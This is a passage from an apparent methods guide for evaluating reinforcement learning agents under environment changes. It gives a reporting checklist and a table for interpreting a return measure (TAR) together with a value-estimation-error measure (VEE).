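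### Reporting checklist

- The factors that varied, their training and test ranges, and any pretraining data
- The training, validation and test environments, with the seeds or settings needed to recreate them
- The tuning budget and the rule for choosing checkpoints
- The action rule, time limit and treatment of retries
- Results for the unchanged control, each single change and the combinations
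- The returns of random play and of the reference for attainable reward, in every condition
- TAR, raw and normalised, with failure rates and a worst-case average
- VEE, signed and absolute, with raw predictions, true values and rollout details
- The number of training runs, levels and episodes, with intervals that reflect all three
- Individual results for every training run, including failures

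### Reading the two measures together

TAR is high or low relative to the attainable reward in the same condition. VEE is high or low according to its absolute value. Comparing it with the control shows whether the change caused it. The evaluator should set the thresholds before running the test.

| TAR | VEE | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The agent acts well and predicts its reward accurately under this change | Whether the change required different behaviour, and whether larger changes give the same result |
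| High | High | The agent acts well, but its predictions are unreliable | Discounting and reward scale, then whether the error was already present in the control |
| Low | Low | The agent does badly and predicts a correspondingly low value | Whether the critic predicts low values everywhere, and whether failures come too late to affect the discounted value |
| Low | High | If VEE is positive, the agent fails while predicting more reward than it will get. If VEE is negative, it does badly but predicts even less | The sign of the error, then whether the predictions fell at all after the change |
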